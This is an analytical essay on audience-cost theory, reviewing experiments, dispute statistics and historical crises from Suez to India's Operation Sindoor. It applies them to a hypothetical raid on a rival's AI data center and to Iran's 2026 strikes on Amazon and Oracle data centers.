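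Past crises give a less direct reason to think that claiming an attack would provoke the public. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang conclude from their reading of such crises that incidents anger people more when they are explicit, public and intentional, and when nobody apologizes. They note that public apologies reduced tension after several incidents, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A raid that a government claims as deliberate policy is explicit, public and intentional, and the government can hardly apologize for it. But they chose their cases because provocation seemed to have occurred, and their experiment didn't test this pattern.

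A leader can decide not to retaliate even when an attack has provoked the public. In 1962 Soviet forces shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. President Kennedy resisted pressure from his commanders to strike back and settled the crisis with a deal.

### Chinese leaders who protest and then hold back

The experiments above asked what people want their government to do. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, studied whether Chinese citizens disapprove of a government that does too little, which is closer to what d measures. They ran two survey experiments and also studied the real case of American naval patrols in the South China Sea. Leaders who pointed to a foreign provocation, whether real, exaggerated, remembered or hypothetical, met more disapproval if they then failed to take tough action. A leader who denounces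 a raid to rally his public may therefore be raising d himself.

In Al Majalla's *China's Self-Defeating Nationalism*, Jessica Chen Weiss describes the patrol study she conducted with Dafoe. They surveyed Chinese internet users after the US Navy resumed the patrols. Disapproval of the Chinese government, which did not use force or harass the ships, rose in the following days. Respondents were judging their own government after a real event, which is an advantage over an invented crisis, but other news in the same days could have changed their opinions. The United States also carried out the patrols openly, so the study can't show whether people would have minded less if it hadn't.

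Weiss and Dafoe's 2019 experiments showed that tough talk doesn't always backfire on a leader who then holds back. In Weiss's account, the Chinese government limited the short-term damage with bluster, including announcements that its forces had driven the Americans away. Weiss also reports in *Public Opinion and Escalation in the East and South China Sea* that internet users reminded of China's "national humiliation" by foreign powers between the 1840s and the 1940s were more likely to approve of the government's current foreign policy.

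These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that invoking past provocations makes inaction more damaging. Different wording may explain the discrepancy. Denouncing an outrage invites people to ask what the leader will do about it, whereas announcing that the enemy has fled implies that he has already acted.

After a raid on a data center, the attacker's statement could affect what the leader of the attacked state can tell the public. If the attacker stays silent, the leader can blame an electrical fire or say that air defenses stopped most of the drones, and nobody abroad has a strong reason to contradict him. If the attacker claims the raid and publishes video of the burning cooling plant, both stories become harder to maintain. The leader may then have to denounce the attack and, if he does nothing more, risk the disapproval that Dafoe, Liu and colleagues found. China's government,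 though, has extensive control over what the public reads and could keep a foreign claim out of the news while it decided how to respond.

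## What statistics on past disputes show

From the 1990s, political scientists also tested audience cost theory against long lists of past disputes. If democratic leaders suffer more for backing down, as Fearon suggested, rivals should take their threats more seriously and give way more often. The researchers had no measure of audience costs, so most used a country's level of democracy as a stand-in.

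Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, explains that selection effects prevent researchers from measuring audience costs by counting how many leaders lost office after threatening force and backing down. A researcher can observe an audience cost only when a leader incurs it, and a leader who expects a large one usually avoids it.

### The retreats that never happen

Suppose 300 autocrats and 300 democrats are each considering a bluff, a threat they would drop if the rival resisted. A successful bluff is worth 20 to each leader, and rivals give way half the time. The average gain is 10 and the average loss is half the leader's audience cost, so bluffing is worthwhile only for leaders whose audience cost is below 20.

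| | Audience costs (100 leaders at each level) | True average | Audience costs of those who bluff | Average among those who back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrats | 5, 15, 25 | 15 | 5, 15 | 10 |
| Democrats | 15, 25, 35 | 25 | 15 | 15 |

A researcher who studied only the leaders who backed down would underestimate audience costs for both autocrats and democrats, and the gap between the two groups would look half as large as it is. Schultz reaches the same two conclusions with a formal model and computer simulations. Leaders whose audience costs made them follow through on a threat are also missing from such a study, because they never backed down. We would therefore expect the historical record to contain few punished leaders whether audience costs were large or hardly existed.

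Rivals select themselves into confrontations in a similar way. Suppose a government is known to bomb any data center that reopens after a raid, so 40% of rivals never try to reopen one. The other 60% value their AI programs enough to rebuild regardless. Only these determined rivals end up in a confrontation, where further threats fail every time. Someone who studied only the confrontations would conclude that the threat was useless, although it had deterred 40% of rivals.

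### Whose threats meet resistance

Schultz and others therefore looked at how the target of a threat behaves. A target that believes the threat should be less likely to respond with military action. The Militarized Interstate Disputes data set, which covers threats and uses of force between states since 1816, records these responses. Targets did respond less often to democracies than to other governments.

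In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that this comparison was misleading because it lumped all autocracies together. Senior officials in a dictatorship can also punish a leader for an empty threat, if they are able to act together against him and foreigners can see this. Nikita Khrushchev did not personally control the Soviet secret police, so his colleagues were able to enlist it before removing him in 1964, and nearly all of them kept their jobs afterwards. North Korea's Kim Il Sung, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and gave high offices to relatives, so foreign governments had no reason to think that anyone could punish him for an empty threat.

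Weeks classified the governments that started disputes between 1946 and 1999 by regime type, and adjusted for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute. Targets responded militarily to about 27% of challenges from stable democracies, and to about the same share from single-party states and from monarchies in which the royal family rules together. The figure was 37% for military regimes, though the difference from democracies could be due to chance. It was 48% for "personalist" regimes, in which one leader controls appointments and the security services, and 44% for new democracies, where outsiders can't yet tell whether the formal rules for removing a leader will work.

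So most autocracies had no clear disadvantage. This is consistent with the recent survey in which Americans expected dictators and elected leaders to suffer about equally for making an empty threat. In Weeks's scheme, the credibility of a Chinese threat depends less on the absence of elections than on whether senior party officials could remove the leader and whether foreigners think they could.

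The measure is a weak point because a target that doesn't respond militarily has not necessarily given in. If the rival in the data center case rebuilt the site without responding militarily, it would count as not resisting, even though the raid had failed to stop the program.

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) re-examined the most commonly used data sets and found that they contain few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. Many of the recorded disputes are military incidents in which nobody demanded anything. Downes and Sechser then used a data set designed for the question, which records compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and whether the target complied. In it, democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other governments.

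Kurizaki and Whang (2014), in slides for a Tokyo talk titled *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes & Informational Effects of Audience Costs*, list this study among those that ignore selection bias, because it includes only cases in which a leader had already decided to make a threat. The objection is reasonable. Democratic leaders whose threats were more believable might use that advantage to demand more, or to take on tougher rivals, until their threats succeeded no more often than other leaders' threats. We could then infer little about credibility from equal success rates. But the earlier evidence for a democratic advantage is still weak, because it came from data with few actual threats.

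### Working backwards from what leaders do

One way around the selection problem is to use all of leaders' choices, including decisions not to make a threat, to estimate how bad they think backing down would be. Kurizaki and Whang do this with a simple game in which one state decides whether to challenge another. If it does, the other concedes or resists, and if the other resists, the challenger fights or backs down. Each outcome has a value for each side, which depends on factors such as military power and democracy, plus a random element. These values determine how often challenges, concessions, retreats and wars should occur, and a computer searches for the values that best match what happened. The audience cost is the difference in value to the challenger between backing down and never having made the challenge.

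Kurizaki and Whang conclude that audience costs exist under all types of government, are larger in democracies and make the target more likely to concede. According to their slides, the data cover 93 crises from 1919 to 1939 and 2,094 cases in which no challenge took place. The target conceded in 44 of the crises and the challenger fought in 37. The challenger backed down in only 12, so there is little direct evidence of retreats. Most of the information about audience costs therefore comes from the cases in which leaders made no challenge.

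This works only if the model includes the right reasons for leaders' caution. Snyder and Borghard (2011) argue in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that leaders may avoid bluffs because bluffing is bad policy, not just because they fear punishment for inconsistency. A model that omits the first motive would count some ordinary prudence as fear of an audience.

In the 2014 estimates, each extra point on a democracy scale from −10 to 10 makes backing down 0.41 units worse for the challenger, but also makes war 0.37 units worse. Across the whole scale, backing down becomes 8.2 units worse and war 7.3 units worse, so once the rival has resisted, the most democratic leader has only 0.9 units more reason to fight than the most autocratic one. This resembles the survey of Israelis, who disliked both an empty threat and the use of force.

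Kurizaki and Whang also assume that audience costs vary linearly with the level of democracy. If Weeks is right about how much autocracies differ, that assumption is too simple.

### Estimating a cost for each country

Some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science because they are hard to observe. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) estimate a separate audience cost for each country, covering 125 countries according to their summary of the study. Their model also lets disputes recur, because a leader may accept embarrassment today if he expects a long peace to follow.

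In their game, two countries begin each month at peace, in crisis or at war. Each chooses a peaceful action, a crisis-level action such as a threat, or an attack, without knowing what the other will do. The more hostile choice determines where they start the next month. If one country threatens and the other does nothing, for example, both begin the next month in crisis. A country incurs its audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent keeps the dispute going or makes it worse, but not if both de-escalate together.

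Each country also has its own costs of making threats or attacking, and its own preferences among peace, crisis and war. It values next month's payoff at 90% of this month's. When deciding whether to back down, it must consider what the opponent will do now and how both are likely to behave for years afterwards.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco fitted this game to 180 months of data on disputes between 179 pairs of countries, from 1993 to 2007. More than 95% of the months were peaceful. For each pair, 18 equations ensure that each country's expectations match the other's behavior, with one equation for each action either country can take at peace, in crisis or at war. A computer then searches for the audience costs and other values that make the recorded months most likely. The estimate of a country's audience cost comes mostly from how often the country starts disputes and how often it backs down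 in them.

They then calculated what would happen in each pair if one country's audience cost rose slightly. They counted every pair twice, once for each country's increase.

| Effect of a higher audience cost in one country | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| The country starts more disputes | 81% |
| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
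| The two spend more time at peace in the long run | 65% |

The third result can hold even though a country with a higher audience cost has more to lose if a dispute goes badly, because its opponent is also more likely to give way. Suppose a country gains 10 if its opponent concedes and loses 3 if it backs down. With a 20% chance of a concession, it loses 0.4 on average by starting a dispute. If a larger audience cost doubles the loss to 6 but raises the chance of a concession to 50%, the country gains 2 on average, so it starts the dispute.

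Earlier statistical studies found that higher audience costs discourage countries from starting disputes. They used stand-ins for audience costs, such as democracy, and did not model how opponents adjust. The newer finding implies that, in the data center case, a striker who can commit more firmly to another raid may deter the rival from rebuilding, but may then be tempted to use the same advantage to make further demands.

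The estimates suggest that higher audience costs make peace more likely overall, because opponents become more reluctant to start disputes. When both countries' audience costs rise equally, 80% of pairs become more peaceful. These results are calculated from the fitted model, not from observing countries whose audience costs changed. If the model leaves out something important about why leaders start disputes, the percentages could be wrong.

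The effect of audience costs can differ within one pair of countries, as it does for Israel and Lebanon. According to the estimates, a higher audience cost for Israel makes peace more likely, but a one-unit increase for Lebanon lowers the probability of peace by about 10 percentage points. When Lebanon's audience cost is higher, both countries start fewer disputes, but those that do occur last three to four months longer over the range that Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco examined. This is close to the worry about lock-in, that commitments may prevent some confrontations and make the rest harder to end.

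Democracies have somewhat larger audience costs on average, but the relationship is weak, and having a rival matters more. Among countries that are not firmly autocratic, those with a long-standing rival, such as the United States and India, average 14 in the model's units. Those that have a directly elected leader and no such rival average 17. Autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader, including China, average 12, and those without them average 8. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters give leaders more leeway in disputes with rivals. Two governments competing over AI might therefore be less able to tie their hands against each other than their political systems alone would suggest, and American and Chinese leaders may differ little in this respect.

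These figures may also include more than domestic punishment, because the model measures how unwilling a country is to back down first, whatever the reason. A government that fears looking weak to its allies could have a high "audience cost" even if nobody at home cared.

### Attacks that governments claim or deny

The dispute data record threats and military acts, but seldom whether the responsible government publicly acknowledged them. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's coding would count a drone raid on a data center as an attack, and so as a month of war, whether or not the government publicly claimed it. If nobody could identify the attacker, the raid would probably not appear in the data. Successful private threats are often missing too, so we can't use the data to judge whether the private promise in the worked example would work better than a public one.

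The studies also treat audience costs as a feature of a country or its political system. In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's game, the cost stays the same throughout a dispute, so a leader can't raise it by making a speech. The striker's leader needs to know how much his own audience cost would rise if he claimed the raid or promised another, which he can't learn from an average for his country.

Researchers could record whether the attacker claimed each attack in the data, then compare what followed claimed and unclaimed attacks. But governments choose which attacks to claim. If they mostly claim attacks on rivals too weak to hit back, little retaliation will follow claimed attacks, even if claiming makes retaliation more likely. A better comparison might use attacks that leaked at a time the attacker hadn't chosen. There may be few of these, and a leak is not the same as a claim, since the attacker's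 leader can still refuse to comment.

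## What historians find in past crises

Unlike statistical averages, minutes of meetings, opinion polls and parliamentary debates can sometimes show whether a leader in a particular crisis feared breaking his word, or whether his rival was counting on that fear. Scholars who have studied these records for well-known crises have found leaders who worried a great deal about opinion at home, but very little sign that rivals gave way because of it.

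### Looking for the most promising cases

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, the political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They took the crises involving the United States from a standard list and rated each by how clear the threat was, whether it came with a display or use of force, and how the crisis ended. Then they chose the cases that audience costs should explain most easily. Some involved a clear ultimatum. In others, officials privately feared punishment for backing down, or a scholar had already argued that a leader's own rhetoric had trapped him.

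The best evidence for audience costs would be a public that opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished him for not carrying out the threat. Such voters would have got the policy they wanted, so only the broken promise could explain their anger. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this, but the test may be too demanding. In Kertzer and Brutger's survey experiment, people who disliked force objected mostly to the threat itself, while hawks objected to the retreat. We would therefore expect few dovish publics to punish a retreat, even if audience costs are common among other publics.

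### Suez, Tehran and the Himalayas

In 1956 Britain and France made an unusually clear threat against Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalized the Suez Canal in July. At the end of October, they gave Egypt 12 hours to pull its troops back from the canal and admit British and French forces, or they would intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary". Nasser refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force at the northern end of the canal, then stopped on November 6 after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

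Most British voters seem to have been relieved when their prime minister, Anthony Eden, backed down over Suez in 1956, even though voters in survey experiments punish a leader more for backing down after a limited use of force. In September, 49% disapproved of sending an ultimatum and 34% approved. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with the way Eden had handled the crisis. He resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, although some hawkish Conservatives may have gently pushed him to go. His party won a larger majority at the next election. His critics mostly blamed him for getting Britain into an untenable position and for lying to Parliament about a secret plan with Israel. The few who condemned the withdrawal had wanted military action from the start.

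Eden could also say that he had deferred to Washington, and in experiments that kind of excuse cancels the penalty for backing down. Suez is therefore good evidence that a government can abandon an ultimatum and survive, but weaker evidence that voters don't care about a broken promise.

There is no sign that Nasser thought about audience costs either. According to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, films of an antiwar rally in London's Trafalgar Square led him to cancel plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla. Eden's dependence on the public had made his threat less believable.

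President Jimmy Carter did suffer for his handling of the Iran hostage crisis. Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The following April, Carter said that if new sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was "some sort of military action". A week later he had to abort a rescue mission, and he took no further military action. But the public had turned hawkish before his threat. By January, 58% of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action, and in early April 71% agreed that the United States was "at the mercy of the Ayatollah". Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that Carter's actions against Iran hadn't matched his threats. They acknowledge that pollsters never asked about this, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence.

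Carter's warnings to Iran not to harm the hostages or put them on trial, some of them private, seem to have worked, but his demand to release them did not. Snyder and Borghard conclude that the result depended on what he demanded rather than on whether he made the threat in public.

Prime Minister Nehru's border dispute with China, which ended in the war of 1962, looks more like lock-in. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that Nehru was trapped by the nationalist passions he had aroused by publishing his letters to Beijing. Nehru allegedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he agreed to a territorial swap. Snyder and Borghard call that remark disingenuous because Nehru dominated Indian politics. They also point out that he chose to move troops forward at the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had died down, and that he and the public both expected India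 to win. If they are right, his public commitment only reinforced a course he already favored.

### Why audience costs seldom seemed to matter

Snyder and Borghard give four reasons for finding so little evidence of audience costs. One is that leaders avoid clear threats because they want to learn more about the rival before deciding whether to fight. They warn of "grave consequences" and leave the time, place and means open. Later they can say that the rival's action wasn't what they meant, or that they have already responded with a milder step, such as an Olympic boycott.

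Voters also care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches an earlier speech. In 1994, only 31% of Americans supported President Clinton's threatened invasion of Haiti, so he had little to fear from voters if he dropped the threat, yet Haiti's leaders gave in. Third, voters care about national honor, but they feel an insult to it whether or not their leader has promised to respond.

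Finally, authoritarian rivals don't seem to read threats the way the theory requires. A rival would have to find out how the other leader's public felt, judge whether that public would punish an empty threat, and work out whether the leader feared this. Psychologists have found that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to think it acts because it wants to rather than because it is under pressure.

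In the worked example, the points about policy and honor concern w (the value of a second strike to the striker's leader), not a (the audience cost). Suppose hawkish voters make a second strike worth 30 more to every leader. The range of w then runs from −50 to 50, and the chance of a second strike rises from 0.2 to 0.5, as it does with a promise and an audience cost of 30. The rival has no reason to care which of these makes the leader more likely to attack, but the striker's leader does, because a promise adds nothing if voters would be just as angry at inaction without one.

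Snyder and Borghard accept that audience costs sometimes appear as a secondary problem when the public is already hawkish, and that historical records can't easily separate pressure from hawkish voters from pressure to keep a promise. Experiments can separate them, and in Kertzer and Brutger's study, hawks did judge a leader who made an empty threat more harshly than one who made no threat. A promise therefore probably does add some pressure when voters are hawkish, but we can't tell from these crises how much.

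### The Cuban missile crisis

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similarly skeptical conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012), a study of about a dozen great power crises. As Slantchev summarizes the argument, democratic leaders prefer not to commit themselves publicly, their rivals ignore such commitments when they are made, and other factors explain the outcomes better than audience costs do.

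The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a natural test for both sides because a democratic leader made public threats, a dictator backed down, and recordings survive of the Americans' private discussions. On September 4, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles in Cuba. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that the administration had issued the warning because of domestic politics, without seriously expecting the Soviets to place missiles there.

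By October 16, 1962, Kennedy knew the Soviet missiles were in Cuba. He told his advisers that he should have said the previous month that "we don't care". Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. On October 22 he publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade. The next day his brother Robert told him that he would have been impeached if he hadn't acted, and Kennedy agreed.

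Snyder and Borghard point out that Kennedy may have had foreign reactions in mind when he regretted his warning, although his regret sounds like fear of an audience cost. Bundy was the only person to use the word "audience" in the meetings, and he meant the Soviets and the NATO allies. Also, 70% of Americans already wanted tougher action against Fidel Castro's government, though not war, before they learned of the missiles.

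The September warning also did not determine what Kennedy did. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara noted that Kennedy had promised action without saying what kind, so surveillance and a blockade might be enough to keep the promise. The Kennedys also worried about appearing too belligerent. The Soviets had offered to trade their missiles for American ones in Turkey, and Robert Kennedy thought that ordinary people would find this reasonable and would wonder why if the United States bombed Cuba instead.

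The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seems to have given little thought to Kennedy's position at home. He expected Kennedy to keep quiet about any missiles until after the November elections, by which time they would be operational. One aide recalled that nobody had realized publicizing the proposed trade would create difficulties for the White House. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove U.S. missiles from Turkey.

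Slantchev criticizes Trachtenberg for treating Soviet and Russian reactions inconsistently. Trachtenberg dismisses Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko's concern about American audience costs in 1962 but relies on a Russian ambassador's lack of concern about British ones in 1878. The criticism is fair, but Gromyko's concern is weak evidence for the theory. According to Snyder and Borghard, he told Khrushchev that putting missiles in Cuba would cause a "political explosion" in the United States, and Khrushchev went ahead anyway. Gromyko said this well before Kennedy's September warning, so he was predicting anger at the missiles rather than at a broken promise.

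### Whether the skeptics contradict themselves

Slantchev's main objection is that Trachtenberg has to assume audience costs are real in order to explain why leaders avoid public commitments. Slantchev argues that if leaders avoid these commitments because they would tie their hands, rivals have reason to take them seriously, and if rivals are right to ignore them as worthless, leaders have no reason to avoid them.

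Slantchev also finds support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile. Under pressure from an angry public, Prime Minister Lord Salisbury published his hard-line position, and afterwards he could not make even minor concessions. In 1911 Germany's foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco. His government later appeared to accept a humiliating defeat, which Trachtenberg says came at "a huge political price." The German case is stronger evidence because at Fashoda, as Snyder and Borghard note, the public and some ministers were demanding firmness before Salisbury committed himself.

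These cases make it hard to deny that audience costs exist, but the charge of inconsistency is only partly right, because leaders can have other reasons to avoid public threats. Trachtenberg argues that they also fear provoking the rival or alarming other countries, and Slantchev accepts this.

A public commitment can also bind a leader without the rival noticing. Slantchev thinks this would require opponents who are "consistently and persistently dense", but they might miss the commitment just because they are poorly informed about the other country's politics or preoccupied with their own. Khrushchev consulted no experts on the United States before sending missiles to Cuba. In 1959, according to research on a Chinese leadership meeting, Mao Zedong took criticism from the Indian media as a sign that India's government supported rebels in Tibet. However, the Americans in Takei and colleagues'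 survey expected a foreign leader to suffer for making an empty threat.

If Trachtenberg is right on both points, public commitments can make an attack much more likely without deterring the rival, so they are more dangerous than either the theory or a simple dismissal of it would suggest. In the worked example, suppose the leader would lose 30 by breaking his promise, but the rival thinks he would lose nothing. The rival puts the chance of a second strike at 0.2 and rebuilds, when the promise has in fact raised it to 0.5.

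Slantchev agrees with Trachtenberg that factors other than audience costs better explain the outcome of many crises. His reply therefore makes a stronger case that audience costs exist than that they help a leader coerce a rival.

### Attacks that neither side admits

These studies are mostly about threats, but the political scientist Austin Carson has studied how rivals handle secret military operations that both know about. His main example is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), a review of Carson's book *Secret Wars*, quotes American intelligence memos from 1951 and 1952 that described "a de facto air war". The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, with more than 150 aircraft flying daily combat missions. The US government said nothing publicly and declassified many of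 the documents only about half a century later.

In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020), reviewer John Schuessler reports an estimate that 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel took part in the Korean War. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 aircraft.

Carson argues that both governments stayed quiet to keep the war from spreading. In his view, the main dangers are that hawks at home will push a leader to retaliate and that each government will misread how far the other intends to go. Secrecy keeps hawks from learning about the provocation, and it suggests to the rival that the intervening state is willing to fight but wants to keep the war limited. *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), Carson's article on the Korean War, calls the rival's silence "tacit collusion". The two governments need no agreement because each can see that the other is staying quiet.

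Even a leaked secret can work this way, because a government that refuses to acknowledge what everyone knows still signals some restraint. Carson examined 16 interventions in four wars, and 12 fitted his theory in both the outcome and the reasons behind it.

The leaders Carson studies take domestic audiences seriously, as Slantchev would expect. But they use secrecy to avoid public pressure, which fits Trachtenberg's view that leaders prefer to keep their freedom of action.

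In Goddard's roundtable, Schuessler argues that major powers kept these interventions secret because they could tolerate losing the wars concerned. He doubts that they would behave the same way in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. The theory may also not apply to a raid on an AI program if governments believe that falling behind in AI would be disastrous.

Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, notes that a leader who hides an operation may look passive to voters, and that a leak could make him appear to have evaded democratic checks. Few of Carson's cases are covert interventions by democracies, and the United States often combined covert interventions with open ones. For example, it hid its operations in Laos while fighting openly in Vietnam.

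The Soviet and American pilots also fought over a third country, where few outsiders could see them. A raid on a large data center would be much harder to hide. Winter-Levy points out that commercial satellites, smartphones and amateur investigators now expose covert operations more often, and says that Carson expects governments to rely more on open secrets. Israel's 2007 raid on the Syrian reactor is a closer match than Korea because the target was on Syria's own territory, and both governments avoided acknowledging the attack. We can't know what would have happened in either case if someone had made the truth public, so the evidence that silence prevented a wider war is indirect.

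### India's claimed strikes on Pakistan

India, by contrast, has publicly claimed three attacks on Pakistan, a nuclear-armed rival. In 2016, after militants attacked an army base at Uri in Kashmir, India announced that its soldiers had raided across the line dividing the region. Pakistan denied that the raid had taken place, so it did not need to retaliate. In 2019, after a suicide bombing at Pulwama killed Indian security forces, India bombed a site inside Pakistan and publicly claimed the strike. Pakistan retaliated from the air the next day.

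The third attack, Operation Sindoor, was much larger. On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Kashmir, and on May 7 India began striking what it called terrorist bases in Pakistan. RUSI's *Calibrated Force* describes considerable restraint on the first day, followed by strikes on Pakistani air bases, which India had not targeted since their 1971 war. The fighting lasted four days and killed at least 70 people, according to eNCA's *What we know about deadly Delhi car blast*.

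The growing size of India's strikes could be a sign of lock-in, since claiming one strike might have made it harder for Prime Minister Narendra Modi to do less the next time. But he had taken a hard line on Pakistan long before he ordered any of them. According to The Caravan's *Why Modi did not go on a Pakistan-bashing spree* (2025), when he was head of a state government in November 2008, he blamed Pakistan for the attacks in Mumbai before any evidence was available and demanded decisive action. A leader with those views, whose voters shared them, might well have struck in 2019 and 2025 without having claimed anything earlier. To find out whether each claim bound him, we would also have to examine any attacks on India after which it did nothing.

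On May 12, after the ceasefire, Modi said that India had only "suspended" its retaliation and would watch how Pakistan behaved, according to the official English text published by PMINDIA, the prime minister's website. He committed India to giving "a fitting reply" to any terrorist attack, on its own terms. India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" or distinguish between terrorist masterminds and a government that sponsored them. Raja Mohan (2025), in *India's New Counter-terror Doctrine*, saw this as transforming a security doctrine that had long stressed restraint.

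News reports often attribute a blunter promise to Modi. The Strategist quotes him as saying in May that India would treat any future act of terror as "an act of war", and eNCA has a similar quotation. Those words are not in the text of the May 12 speech, which leaves India free to decide what counts as a fitting reply. A promise to treat an attack as war would be much harder to satisfy with arrests.

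The test came on November 10, 2025, when a car bomb exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi. Reported death tolls range from nine to fifteen. One day after the Pahalgam attack, India had said that the gunmen had links across the border. This time the Cabinet called the bombing a terrorist incident and, according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2025), ordered investigators to identify the perpetrators, their collaborators and "sponsors". Modi promised justice but did not mention Pakistan.

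India responded with police work. A year later, Outlook India's *Red Fort Blast* (2026) reported over 300 arrests and 73 deportations. Investigators linked the group to an offshoot of Al Qaeda's South Asian branch. In Nanjappa's *Red Fort blast exposed wider terror threat, triggered multi-front counter-terror offensive* (2026), an official called the group homegrown, though partly inspired by a militant organization based in Pakistan. According to Hindustan Times' *Red Fort blast, a year on* (2026), investigators say the plotters thought Islamabad was pursuing a political agenda in Kashmir and saw their own path as different.

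The May pledge therefore didn't compel India to attack Pakistan, but this doesn't prove the pledge was a bluff. If the bombers were homegrown, India had no obvious target in Pakistan. But The Caravan cites a report that one of the bombers' handlers had fled to Pakistan, and says Modi's government had previously blamed Pakistan on far less evidence. It attributes Modi's restraint largely to President Trump's friendlier relations with Pakistan, Pakistan's new defense pact with Saudi Arabia, and India's own weaknesses. Analysts quoted in *India holding back on blaming Pakistan for Delhi blast* (Dutta, 2025) also point to the international fallout from the May strikes.

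On either reading, the government had a good excuse. It controlled the investigation, so it could largely decide whether the condition for a strike had been met. To know whether Modi suffered an audience cost anyway, we would need polls asking Indians whether they disapproved of the restraint, and why.

The pledge may still have made the government more cautious about assigning blame. eNCA reported that public expectations of a strong response were extremely high, and that the security agencies were under pressure to produce an airtight case because of what might follow from assigning blame. After such a pledge, naming Pakistan would have come close to announcing a strike, so a government that didn't want another war had a reason not to name it.

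It is also unclear whether the claimed strikes have deterred Pakistan. The Delhi bombing is weak evidence that they failed to if the plotters weren't acting for Islamabad. But an opinion article, Hindustan Times' *India needs a new deterrence doctrine* (2026), argues that Pakistan seems willing to risk another operation like the one in May 2025. India has continued to make public threats. In August 2026 its national security adviser, Ajit Doval, said that India could "hit hard" whatever the consequences, according to The Week's *Ajit Doval breaks silence on Operation Sindoor* (2026).

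Modi's public position on diplomacy may have been more binding. In the May speech he said that "terror and talks cannot go together", and fifteen months later Outlook India's *What India’s Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) reported that New Delhi had narrowed the scope for talks. A promise not to negotiate is much easier to keep than a promise to launch missiles at a nuclear power.

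## Claimed attacks on data centers in 2026

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers and spoke publicly about the attacks. Iran's strikes in March were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war, as Kahn reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). All three were already fighting open wars, and none was trying to stop a rival from building advanced AI. But these attacks are closer to the invented raid than any earlier case, because governments had to decide what to say after hitting the same kind of target.

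### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. Amazon first said that "objects" had struck one of its buildings and later blamed drones, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

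Fars, an Iranian news agency, said afterwards that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. If RUSI is right about the debris, Iran was taking credit for an accident. The American military does use Amazon's cloud, including to run the AI model Claude for some intelligence work. RUSI thinks that Iran was very unlikely to have known whether these sites did military work and that the strikes were mostly a message to everyone supporting the American military.

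On March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, threatened the facilities of 18 companies, including Nvidia, Google, Oracle and Boeing. They accused the companies of supplying data for the assassination of Iranians. Two days later they said they had struck Oracle's data center in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The Guards presented the Bahrain strike as carrying out their threat. They said the United States and Israel had ignored the warning by striking Iranians again on April 1, and vowed to punish more companies "more severely" if this continued, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026).

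In July the Guards claimed another attack on Amazon in Bahrain. They described it as retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant that Iran was building at Darkhovin.

| | Earlier public threat | What Iranian forces or media claimed | What others confirmed or denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | None reported; Iranian media published a target list afterwards | A deliberate attack on the Bahrain site | Amazon confirmed drone damage in both countries |
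| April 2 | On March 31, against 18 companies | Strikes on Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain, the latter "destroyed" | Dubai's government called the Oracle claim false; nobody independently verified the Bahrain claim |
| July | On April 2, of more severe punishment | Cruise missiles "destroyed" Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain | Bahrain said it had intercepted attacks, but not what they hit; Amazon's public status page showed no new damage there |

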